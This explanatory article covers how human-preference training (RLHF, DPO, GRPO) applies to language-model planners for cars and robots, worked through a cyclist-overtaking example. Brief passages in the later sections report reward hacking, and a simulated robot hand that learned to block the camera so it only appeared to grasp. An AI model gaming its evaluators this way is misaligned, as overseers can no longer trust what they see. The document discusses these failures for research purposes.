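# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for language-model planners that drive vehicles and control robots

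## What is a language-model planner, and how does human feedback train it?

A planner is the part of a vehicle or robot that chooses what the machine does next, such as which manoeuvre a car makes, which chore a household robot starts, or which path either takes. A controller then turns that choice into steering, braking or motor commands. A language-model planner uses a large model, trained on text and usually images, to make the choice.

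Engineers usually train such a planner to reproduce what human drivers or operators did, and then train it further on judgements of its outputs. When the judgements come from people, the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the planner learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an NVIDIA paper on a driving planner, credits the method to Christiano and colleagues (2017).

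Language models came late to driving. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, trace the route. Older systems chained separate modules for mapping, detecting objects, predicting motion and planning, with hand-written interfaces between them, and a mistake early in the chain spread to everything after it. Later systems learned to go straight from camera images to actions. They drove well in common situations and poorly in rare ones, gave no reasons, and could not take an instruction in words. Vision-language-action models, which take images and text and output actions or trajectories, are the attempt to repair this by putting a language model in the middle. (A trajectory is a timed sequence of future positions that the vehicle intends to follow.)

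For example, a planner may be driving a car on a two-lane road when it comes up behind a cyclist riding at 18 km/h, with another car some way off in the opposite lane and approaching. The planner can follow at the cyclist's speed, hang back and wait for the oncoming car to go by before passing, or overtake now. All three may be legal and free of collisions, but people will still disagree about which is best, and one person may answer differently when there is a child on the bicycle.

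### What the planner puts out

Some planners output words or code. The planner in *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) chooses an aggressive or conservative driving mode and recommends accelerating, keeping speed or slowing down. Another module then works out the path. In *ADRD* (2025), a language model turns written driving tactics into a program function that takes road conditions as input and returns one of five actions: idle, lane left, lane right, faster or slower. Behind the cyclist, such a function might return "slower" for as long as the oncoming car is near. Hu and colleagues use the term "dual system" for a slow language model that guides a fast conventional planner. They see an advantage in this design because the conventional planner can enforce physical limits.

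People can read a plan written in words, but it is too imprecise for a car to steer by. *GAPL* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "Slowly turn right", which is so vague that the vehicle may stall or behave oddly and risk a side collision. "Overtake the cyclist carefully" is also too vague, because it doesn't specify how far to pull out or when to move back in.

Other planners produce motion tokens, which stand for small movements. A language model generates text one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, and a designer can add motion tokens to that vocabulary. *AutoVLA-D* (2026) uses three for each time step, one each for forward movement, sideways movement and change in heading. Each quantity has 256 possible values, so the planner has 768 motion tokens. Adding up the steps gives the trajectory. This method introduces rounding error because the vehicle's true movement rarely matches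 the available values exactly.

In a third design, a separate network attached to the language model, called a head, generates a continuous trajectory. A diffusion or flow head starts from random noise and uses the language model's internal state to refine it into a smooth path over several passes. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) joins a language backbone of 32 billion parameters to a diffusion head of 2.3 billion. Each trajectory has 64 points, spaced 0.1 seconds apart, and reaches 6.4 seconds ahead. If the car follows the cyclist at 5 metres per second, the points are half a metre apart and end 32 metres up the road. The trajectory for overtaking extends further and curves out towards the oncoming lane.

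Real systems mix these designs. Alpamayo 2 Super can also output reasoning in text and named actions such as "yield". The planner in *Alpamayo-R1* generates reasoning text and then motion tokens, and a flow head converts the result into a continuous path. Models that write the coordinates out as digits are a borderline case. *AutoVLA-D* calls these digit strings "continuous" trajectories, although the model produces them token by token.

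Papers disagree about whether digits are a good enough output. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that writing waypoints as text is slow and ignores the geometry and physics of a moving vehicle. In the *AutoVLA-D* experiments, however, digits worked better than motion tokens as the final output. A planner that generated motion tokens first and digits afterwards scored 92.0 on PDMS, a rule-based driving score out of 100. A rival with a diffusion head, which the same team rebuilt on the same base model, scored 90.7. The gap is small and was measured by one of the competing teams, and it doesn't address the objection about speed.

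### Learning from recorded driving

Imitation learning trains a planner to reproduce recorded human behaviour. Write $x$ for the scene, including any instruction, $y$ for an output, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the planner produces $y$ in scene $x$. Training adjusts the model to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

over the recorded pairs of scene and behaviour. In other words, it makes the recorded behaviour probable. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the algorithms, use the same loss for teaching a chatbot from model answers, where its name is supervised fine-tuning, and for copying an expert's actions, where its name is behavioural cloning.

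When a machine learns to act by copying, its errors can compound, which is a well-known weakness of the method. A small error puts the car somewhere the recorded driver never was, where the planner has no example to copy, so the next error is larger. Zeng and colleagues cite a result that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the length of the task. They also cite newer work in which it does not grow with length, provided that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The problem is easier for chatbots because the effect of adding a word to a text is perfectly predictable, unlike the effect on traffic of pulling out from behind a cyclist.

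Imitation has another weakness that matters more for human feedback, which is that a recording keeps the driver's path but not the reasons for it. If the driver waited behind a cyclist, overtaking might have been dangerous, or the driver might have been in no hurry or looking for a house number. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, write that "Demonstrations record what happened, not what should have happened." *Alpamayo-R1* similarly describes imitation as a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for what the expert was trying to achieve.

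More recordings are of limited help because each scene happened only once and so comes with only one path. Pooling similar scenes can even do harm. Suppose half the drivers follow the cyclist and half swing out by two metres. If a planner outputs a single path and training penalises its squared distance from the recorded paths, the average path gets the lowest penalty. That path is one metre out, close to the cyclist, and no driver took it.

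Diffusion heads can represent several distinct paths without averaging them, but Lu and colleagues found that they tend to settle on one. They took four planners trained by imitation, sampled up to 128 plans per scene, and kept the plan with the best Rater Feedback Score, which measures closeness to trajectories that human raters scored highly. The samples were small variations on the recorded manoeuvre, and even the best of 128 scored below the human-driven path, which scored 8.13. When the team steered the sampling across eight kinds of manoeuvre, such as changing lane, turning and slowing down, the best of 128 reached 9.14. A car on the road cannot use the raters' scores to choose its plan, so 9.14 is a ceiling and a poor guide to how such a planner would drive. Still, the experiment shows that better plans existed and that imitation training had failed to make them likely.

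Measuring a planner by its distance from the recorded path hides this problem because it rewards the clustering that Lu and colleagues describe. Waymo similarly says it introduced the Rater Feedback Score in *WOD-E2E* (2025) because existing measures on recorded scenes often fail to reflect that a scene has several acceptable futures. Learning which of those futures people prefer requires human feedback.

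### RLHF, step by step

RLHF starts with the planner trained by imitation. Engineers freeze a copy of it to serve as the reference policy (a policy maps situations to actions). They then sample two or more outputs for the same scene, such as a plan to wait behind the cyclist and a plan to follow.

People compare the planner's outputs, and each judgment that one plan is better than another is a preference label. Zeng and colleagues say that in chat, such labels usually cost less than model answers written by experts. In driving, labels seem to cost more than demonstrations, because any car with cameras can record demonstrations whenever someone drives it. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, while Lu and colleagues had 438 sequences with rater labels and reserved 100 of them for testing.

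The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a scene and a plan and returns a number $r$ that predicts how highly people would rate the plan. Comparisons contain no such numbers, so the method needs an assumption to link the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers plan $A$ to plan $B$. If the reward model gives waiting 1.2 and following 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives a 69% chance that a person prefers waiting. Training minimises $-\log P$ of the choices people made. A rater who chose waiting adds 0.37 to the loss, and one who chose following adds 1.17. If rater after rater chooses following, training will bring the two scores together and eventually reverse their order.

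This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 also give 69%. A reward model fitted to comparisons therefore has no zero point. This matters for driving because the model can rank two reckless plans without indicating that both are reckless.

The formula can also score two plans as close when people strongly disagree about them. A split of 69 to 31 gives a fitted difference of 0.8 whether everyone finds the plans nearly equal or two camps hold strong and opposite views.

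Finally, the formula assumes that preferences line up in a single order, and those of a group may not. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people, which carries over neatly to the cyclist:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | overtake | follow | wait |
| Dislikes tailing a bicycle | wait | overtake | follow |
| Cautious | follow | wait | overtake |

Although each rater is consistent, two out of three prefer following to waiting, two out of three prefer waiting to overtaking, and two out of three prefer overtaking to following. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, and no three scores can reproduce this cycle. Zeng and colleagues describe methods that drop the single-score assumption and model the pairwise preferences directly, but these make optimisation harder, and most work still uses Bradley–Terry.

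The last step trains the planner against the reward model, and the objective has two parts:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The reward term favours plans with high predicted ratings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence term measures how far the planner's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The reward model was trained only on the kinds of plans people compared. Without the penalty, training could steer the planner towards unusual plans that the reward model overrates, which is one form of reward hacking.

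The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of $\beta$ easy to see:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy follows the cyclist 60% of the time, waits 30% and overtakes 10%, and the rewards are 0.4, 1.2 and −0.5.

| | Follow | Wait | Overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| β = 10 | 59% | 32% | 9% |
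| β = 1 | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 0% |

Training hardly changes the planner if the penalty for changing it is large. With a small penalty, the planner learns to wait almost every time, even though the difference in reward corresponds to only 69 people in 100 preferring that it wait.

The solution multiplies the reference probability, so a plan with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however much people would like it. The clustering that Lu and colleagues found is therefore a problem for RLHF as well as for imitation. If the planner never proposes to overtake, raters never see that plan and no reward can make it more likely.

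Nobody can compute the exact solution for a real planner, because it requires a sum over every possible output. The classic approximation is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman and colleagues (2017). The planner samples outputs, the reward model scores them, and another network, the critic, estimates the expected score at each point in the output. The advantage is the actual score minus the critic's estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, but it limits how much each update can benefit from changing a token's probability. With the common limit of 0.2, raising a token's probability from 10% brings no further benefit beyond 12%.

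All of this requires calculating how probable the planner's output was. This is simple for words and motion tokens: multiply together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The probability of a diffusion head's output can't be calculated this way, so Lu and colleagues add randomness to the refinement passes and record the probability of the random steps that led to each trajectory.

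### DPO, which drops the reward model

PPO keeps several large networks in memory at once and is fiddly to run. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the exact solution above and turns it around. If $\pi^*$ is the best planner for a reward $r$, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum over every possible output that nobody can compute. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same scene, however, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with $y_w$ for the preferred plan and $y_l$ for the rejected one, gives

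$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start of training the planner equals the reference policy, both logarithms are zero, and a pair contributes a loss of 0.69. Suppose a rater preferred waiting to following, and training moves waiting from 30% to 45% and following from 60% down to 45%. With $\beta = 1$ the bracket becomes $\log 1.5 - \log 0.75 = 0.69$, and the loss falls to 0.41.

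Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model, the critic and the sampling of new outputs during training, but keeps the preference labels and the reference policy. Training then looks much like imitation learning, except that each good example is paired with a bad one.

DPO has a drawback, which Zeng and colleagues show with a toy case. The reference policy picks plan 1 or plan 2 with equal probability and never picks plan 3, and the only label says that plan 1 beats plan 2. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once plan 2 has zero probability, however the rest is divided between plan 1 and plan 3, even though no label covers plan 3. The penalised objective rules this out because plan 3 has zero probability under the reference policy and must stay at zero. In the cyclist example, if the labels compare only waiting with following, DPO can shift probability to an unlabelled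 plan, such as squeezing past inside the lane.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a model. Part of their evidence is a comparison on a chat dataset, in which PPO's answers won 42% of the time, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. Because GPT-4 judged the answers and the task was chat, the comparison is weak evidence about driving. The toy case applies better to driving because it concerns labels that cover few of the possible outputs, and driving labels cover very few.

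### GRPO, which drops the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from Shao and colleagues (2024), and it turns up constantly in recent driving papers. It replaces the critic with a simple comparison. The planner samples a group of outputs for the same scene, each output receives a reward, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

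Suppose four plans for the cyclist scene receive rewards of 4, 6, 6 and 8. Subtracting the mean, 6, and dividing by the standard deviation, 1.41, gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. (Some software divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, which changes ±1.41 to ±1.22.) Training makes the plan that scored 8 more likely and the plan that scored 4 less likely, while PPO caps each update and a penalty limits drift from the reference policy. Each plan has a single advantage, so if the car pulls out at a good moment but cuts back in too early, both halves of the manoeuvre receive the same credit.

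If all four plans receive 6, every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Lu and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero instead of undefined. The reward then has no effect on the planner, whether the plans were all excellent or all terrible.

Nearly equal rewards are arguably worse than equal ones. Rewards of 5.99, 6.00, 6.00 and 6.01 give advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, because the formula divides by their tiny standard deviation. The planner is then updated as strongly as it would be for a large difference, even though no rater could see this one. Lu and colleagues blame such groups for much of the difficulty of training planners on preferences, since plans sampled from an imitation-trained planner tend to be near-copies. They instead build each group from two plans for each of eight manoeuvres, so that the sixteen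 plans differ in ways a person would notice.

GRPO takes a reward for every output, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, although they also say at one point that it needs no reward model. The reward can come from a model fitted to human comparisons or from people's ratings of particular trajectories, as in the work of Lu and colleagues. It can also come from another AI model, as in *Alpamayo-R1*, where a large reasoning model grades the planner's reasoning, or from a rule, much as test cases check a piece of code. The formula is the same in every case, and authors often write "preference" or "alignment" for all of them, even though a person judged driving in only some.

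### Open loop and closed loop

One way to check whether a trained planner drives better is an open-loop test, in which the planner produces one plan for a recorded scene and the plan is scored. Suppose the recorded driver waited behind a cyclist and the planner proposes to overtake. A score based on distance from the recording will penalize the plan even if there was ample room to pass. The test also won't show the consequences of a bad plan, because the other road users can't react to it. An oncoming car keeps its recorded speed, and the cyclist stays on the recorded path. NVIDIA makes this point about lane changes, where a replay may keep moving a neighbouring car along its old path regardless of the lane change.

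A closed-loop test carries out the first moments of the plan, in a simulator or on a road, and then runs the planner again from the car's new position. Once the car has pulled out, it has a clearer view past the cyclist and the oncoming driver may be braking, so the planner must decide whether to continue or move back behind the cyclist. Closed-loop tests reveal how the errors of imitation learning accumulate.

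Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different impressions of the same model. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Super has an average open-loop error of 0.911 metres, counting only the best of six plans, compared with 0.916 for a smaller predecessor. In closed-loop simulation on 913 reconstructed scenes, it scores 1.50 compared with 1.37. This is a larger relative gain, although the stated margins of 0.13 and 0.10 overlap.

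The labels "open-loop" and "closed-loop" are not always reliable. *AutoVLA-D* describes NAVSIM, the benchmark behind its PDMS figures, as "non-reactive closed-loop". Non-reactive means that other road users do not respond to the car. The planner in NAVSIM also commits to a single plan, so for the cyclist scene NAVSIM has the main limitation of an open-loop test.

Human feedback on driving is also often limited because it relies on recordings, in which other road users can't react to the path being judged. For example, a person comparing two paths drawn over a recorded scene can see what a cyclist and an oncoming driver did, but has to imagine how they would have reacted if the car had pulled out.

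## What changed when preference learning moved from chat to machines that act?

Chatbots made RLHF famous, but researchers first used human comparisons to train simulated cars, simulated robots and video-game players, and only later applied the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trace the method back to simple simulated robots and Atari games.

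### Simulated cars and robots came first

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, inferred what people wanted from a simulated car by showing them two trajectories and asking which was better. They asked for choices because people struggle to demonstrate some motions, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or to rate them with a number. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, also cite studies suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, so even a perfect recording of someone's own driving would be the wrong thing to copy.

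The reward in this early work was a weighted sum of features that engineers picked by hand, and the comparisons were used to find the weights. In the cyclist scene, two features might be the gap left when passing and the time lost. Suppose plan A leaves 1.5 metres and loses six seconds, while plan B leaves 1.0 metre and loses two. A rater who picks A has indicated that half a metre matters more than four seconds, so every weighting that implies the opposite becomes less likely. The method of Sadigh and colleagues then constructs the next pair so that either answer removes as many of the remaining weightings as possible. That pair might trade half a metre against eight seconds. In simulated driving, this method found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them, and the team followed up with a study on real users.

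*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted features with a neural network. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, declared a tie or said that they couldn't compare them. A Bradley–Terry model predicted their choices from the reward summed over each clip, with a 10% chance that a rater answered at random. The agent trained on the predicted reward while raters continued to compare new clips.

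With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and gave more mixed results. The team also taught behaviours for which no score existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward function by hand and got a less elegant flip.

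In one of these tasks, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent playing the racing game Enduro to stay level with the other cars for much of the time, even though the game rewards overtaking. Changes in the background confused the agent. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the result shows that the method can teach a driving style but provides little evidence of how well ordinary raters could teach one.

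### The turn to chat

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and the team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Preference learning suits chat unusually well. Engineers can submit the same prompt repeatedly, so the answers are easy to compare. By contrast, the clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their raters generally began from different situations, which made the choices harder to interpret. A chat rater can also read the whole output, and the output is meant to be read. Each task ends with the model's response, which the reward model scores, and the next prompt is unrelated.

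### Back to agents that act

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) applied the method in a simulated house, where an agent tries to carry out a person's instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. Two five-minute episodes with different rooms, conversations and tasks have too little in common to rank side by side, so raters at DeepMind watched one episode at a time and marked the moments when the agent got closer to its goal or further from it. They made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes.

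Each mark still works as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. Let $U_t$ be the reward model's estimate of how well the episode is going at time $t$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a positive mark between $t$ and a later time $t'$ trains the model to raise $U_{t'}$ relative to $U_t$, and a negative mark does the opposite. The reward for a single step is the change in the estimate, $r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 when the agent sets off, 1.0 when it holds the tissue roll and 0.4 after it drops the roll. Picking up the roll earns 0.8 and dropping it earns −0.6. The rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first one, so an agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll unless the estimate rises with each repetition.

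The team trained the agent first by imitation, then by imitation and reinforcement learning together. People who gave it live instructions judged 89% of the interactions successful, which is 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. Another agent, trained with rewards coded for six test tasks, did well on those tasks but badly on people's own instructions.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) applied the method to road traffic, training the simulated vehicles that surround a car under test rather than the car's own planner. For each of 500 recorded scenes, raters watched five computer-generated continuations and picked the most realistic. If they rejected all five, the recorded traffic counted as the winner. After training, the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27% to 5% when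 the simulator was also steering them away from collisions. The reward model, fitted to only 200 labelled samples, also improved two other traffic models whose output the raters had never seen.

The evidence for realism is weaker. Cao and colleagues measured it by comparing acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) with recorded driving. The mismatch shrank in most settings but grew from 0.56 to 0.73 when the simulator steered vehicles towards fixed goal points. They do not report having people judge the traffic again after retraining. Realistic driving also differs from good driving, since real traffic includes impatient drivers who squeeze past cyclists.

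### A controller carries out the plan

In chat, the reward model scores the same words the user reads, but in a car, a controller turns the planner's output into motion, and a nearby cyclist encounters only that motion.

Suppose the planner proposes to move 1.5 metres sideways within one second to clear the bicycle. A smooth sideways shift of distance $d$ in time $T$ needs a peak acceleration of about $2\pi d/T^2$, which here is 9.4 m/s², roughly the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. The controller can't follow that path, so the car will pass closer to the cyclist than planned. Over three seconds, the same shift needs about 1.0 m/s², which is easy to follow. A rater who sees both paths drawn from above may still prefer the first, because it keeps the car in its own lane for longer.

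If the car doesn't follow a plan exactly, people who rate the plan may credit the planner with a movement the car never makes. Engineers can reduce this problem by running each plan through a model of the controller and the vehicle before anyone rates it. But the ratings then apply only to that kind of vehicle, so a van with slower steering would need its own.

### Each action changes the next scene

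A long conversation with a chatbot also depends on what the chatbot said earlier, so this difference is one of degree, but it is large on the road. If the car replans every half second and ends up ten centimetres closer to the cyclist than intended each time, it will be 40 centimetres closer after two seconds. The cyclist may wobble or brake in response, and the next camera image can then show a situation that no rater has judged.

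Imitation learning already suffers from this accumulation of errors, and RLHF adds a second model that can fail in the same way. Christiano and colleagues tested training with comparisons collected only at the start, using simulated raters that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. As the agents' behaviour changed, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

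Abramson and colleagues likewise warn that a reward model is useful only for behaviour close to the current agent's. They ran two rounds of feedback and training on one task, building towers. The agent improved after each round and scored above human players after the second. The first round took 55,000 episodes and the second another 66,000. For a car, each new round would require more driving scenes and more raters.

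A rater must also decide how far ahead to look. Abramson and colleagues caution that people may mark whatever progress or setback they can see at that moment, which can make an agent avoid necessary steps that look like setbacks. Dropping back from the cyclist is one such step, since the car loses ground but its cameras get a better view of the oncoming lane.

### Nobody can practise bad overtakes on a real cyclist

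Reinforcement learning needs poor attempts as well as good ones, because it learns from the difference between them. A poor answer from a chatbot in training wastes some computing time and perhaps a minute of a rater's attention, but a vehicle that overtakes badly could kill a cyclist. The amount of practice required is also a problem. A robot trained to backflip needed about 70 hours of simulated experience in addition to an hour of human feedback.

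Planners therefore practise on recordings or in simulators. Abramson and colleagues combined the two by replaying a person's recorded instructions in the simulated house while the agent acted freely. The recorded person could not answer the agent's questions, just as the other drivers in a recorded traffic scene can't react to the car.

Simulated drivers can react, but any errors in how they react will affect what the planner learns. If they always brake for a car on their side of the road, pulling out from behind the cyclist will work every time in training. Raters may miss the error too, because their videos show the oncoming car braking in good time. The work of Cao and colleagues therefore matters for planners, because people's judgements of the surrounding traffic affect what a planner learns about its own choices.

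### Raters watch a picture of the ride

Someone rating an overtake usually watches a video or looks at a path drawn over a camera image or map. They don't feel the braking, and a 1.0-metre gap may look much like a 1.5-metre one.

OpenAI's post describes a failure in training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Human evaluators judged the hand from video, and it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping. Training reinforced behavior that looked successful to the evaluators, so this could happen without any intention to deceive. The team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

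A planner could similarly learn overtakes that only look roomy from the raters' camera angle. Showing raters a second angle, or the clearance in metres, would help. Forces are harder to show. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from their robot tasks because a person watching can't see torques. But a car's passengers feel hard braking and sharp steering, so a driving team that relies on video needs another source for that information, such as acceleration measurements.

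### Which chat methods carry over

The loss for training a reward model carries over unchanged. Ouyang et al. and Cao et al. use the same formula, which can compare two paragraphs or two overtaking maneuvers. Showing raters several outputs at once also works. Picking the best of five yields four comparisons per scene, while a full ranking would yield ten but take longer. Planners that output words or motion tokens can use the PPO, DPO and GRPO update rules as they are.

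Ouyang and colleagues shift all the rewards so that answers written by people average zero. Reward models for driving could also use this step, with recorded human driving as the zero point. Two reckless plans would then both score below zero, provided that the reward model had learned to rank them below ordinary driving.

Other parts of the method need adaptation. Diffusion heads need a substitute for the output probability. Abramson and colleagues and Cao and colleagues kept the original training loss alongside the learned reward, whereas Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Scoring has to cover a drive in which the car replans many times, rather than one finished answer. Ouyang and colleagues could collect most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, but a planner that reaches new situations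 as it improves will probably need new labels. Labellers also need a display that shows speed, distance and clearance well enough for them to tell a good overtake from a bad one.

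## What can a human judgement tell a planner about driving?

What a planner can learn from a person depends on both what engineers show that person and what they ask. In the cyclist scene, a rater might choose between two plans, score one plan out of ten, or write "leave more room". Someone inside the car might grab the wheel or wear electrodes that detect alarm.

| Form of feedback | Who gives it, and what they have seen | Main cost | What it leaves open |
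|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A labeller who has watched two clips or two drawn paths | Two viewings for each answer | Why one plan is better, by how much, and whether either is acceptable |
| Numerical rating | A trained rater, or a passenger after a ride | Teaching raters to use the scale alike | What a given number means to different people |
| Takeover | The driver, who has felt the whole ride | A real car and a real scare | What the planner should have done |
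| Correction in words | A user who has watched one attempt | Composing a sentence, and a model to interpret it | How large a change the user wants |
| Physiological signal | A driver or passenger wearing sensors | Equipment, and participants whose data are unusable | What caused the response, and whether it was good or bad |

### What each kind of answer carries

Pairwise choices are easy to make but provide information slowly. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had three people make 2,000 comparisons of two-second driving clips, which took about ten hours, or 18 seconds per answer. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so at best it halves the number of possible explanations of what the person wants. Singling out one of 1,000 possible weightings of gap against time would take at least ten answers,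 and more in practice, because people make mistakes and the two clips often look alike.

A correction in words can also give the reason. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained a reward model on remarks such as "move farther from the stove". They first trained one encoder to turn robot trajectories into vectors and another to turn sentences into vectors in the same space. If a trajectory has the vector $\phi$ and the remark has the vector $\psi$, then $\phi + \psi$ represents an imagined trajectory that follows the advice. The reward model learns to score the imagined trajectory above the original, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

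It also learns to score that trajectory above the ones that other remarks would have produced. The reasoning is that a person who mentions the stove could have complained about speed instead. In the cyclist scene, "leave more room" would therefore count as evidence that the person wants a wider gap and cares more about the gap than the lost time.

Ten people tried written remarks and pairwise choices with a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Written remarks took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, and scored 23.9% higher on average in the users' survey answers. However, eight of the ten found choosing convenient, while six found writing convenient. The study was small, and driving gives people much more to comment on than this task did. Yang and colleagues also push the vectors of all remarks towards the same length, so a remark gives the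 direction of a change but not its size. "A little more room" and "a lot more room" may therefore change the imagined trajectory by similar amounts.

A takeover comes from someone who felt the braking and was at risk. Suppose the planner pulls out from behind the cyclist and the driver seizes the wheel. The driver may have objected to the oncoming car, the narrow gap or the whole idea of overtaking, and the recording could look the same in each case. It is also uncertain when the driver became alarmed. If the driver takes one second to react, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres before the takeover. The driver's next actions show how to get out of that situation, which may differ from how to avoid it. A ride without a takeover is weak evidence of approval, since a driver may tolerate a lot before intervening.

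Zhuang and colleagues also tried to learn from people without asking them anything. They used scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record people's brain activity while they drove in a virtual-reality simulator and the car in front braked without warning. A surprising event tends to produce a peak in the EEG signal 300 to 500 milliseconds later. The team recruited 32 people but excluded 12 because of motion sickness or too little engagement with the task.

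A small network then learned to predict from images of the scene whether the peak would be strong. It was right 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Reinforcement learning used the network's predictions, so nobody had to wear electrodes during that stage. The simulated car lost reward when the network predicted a strong peak, and also lost 100 points for a collision.

In the emergency-braking test, the resulting planner scored 79 out of 100 for driving. A planner trained on the 2,000 pairwise choices scored 66, and one trained without human feedback scored 16. The reported spreads for the first two were 31 and 39 points over five training runs, so their order could easily change. The team tested only two kinds of traffic situation.

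It is also doubtful that the brain signal is a preference. The participants were driving, not judging a planner, and the signal's peak grows with surprise and mental effort. Penalising the signal teaches a car to avoid demanding situations, which helps with sudden braking but could discourage a difficult but correct manoeuvre. The experiment also doesn't show that the gain depended on brain data, because none of the competing planners used a network trained simply to recognise that the car ahead was braking.

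### How Waymo's raters score a path

*WOD-E2E* contains 4,021 driving recordings of 20 seconds each. Waymo chose them for unusual difficulties, such as road works, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, Waymo's automatic search kept about 0.1%, and people then discarded roughly 70% of what remained.

A rater first watches the whole recording and picks the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible. Under the instructions, the car should already have begun to respond in that frame. A planner tested on that frame also receives the car's movement over the previous four seconds, which may hint at the recorded decision, for example by showing the start of braking.

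A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and gives the rater a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three. At least one must be good driving, and the others should be different manoeuvres that may be worse. The rater can step through time and see where each path would put the car relative to the recorded positions of other road users.

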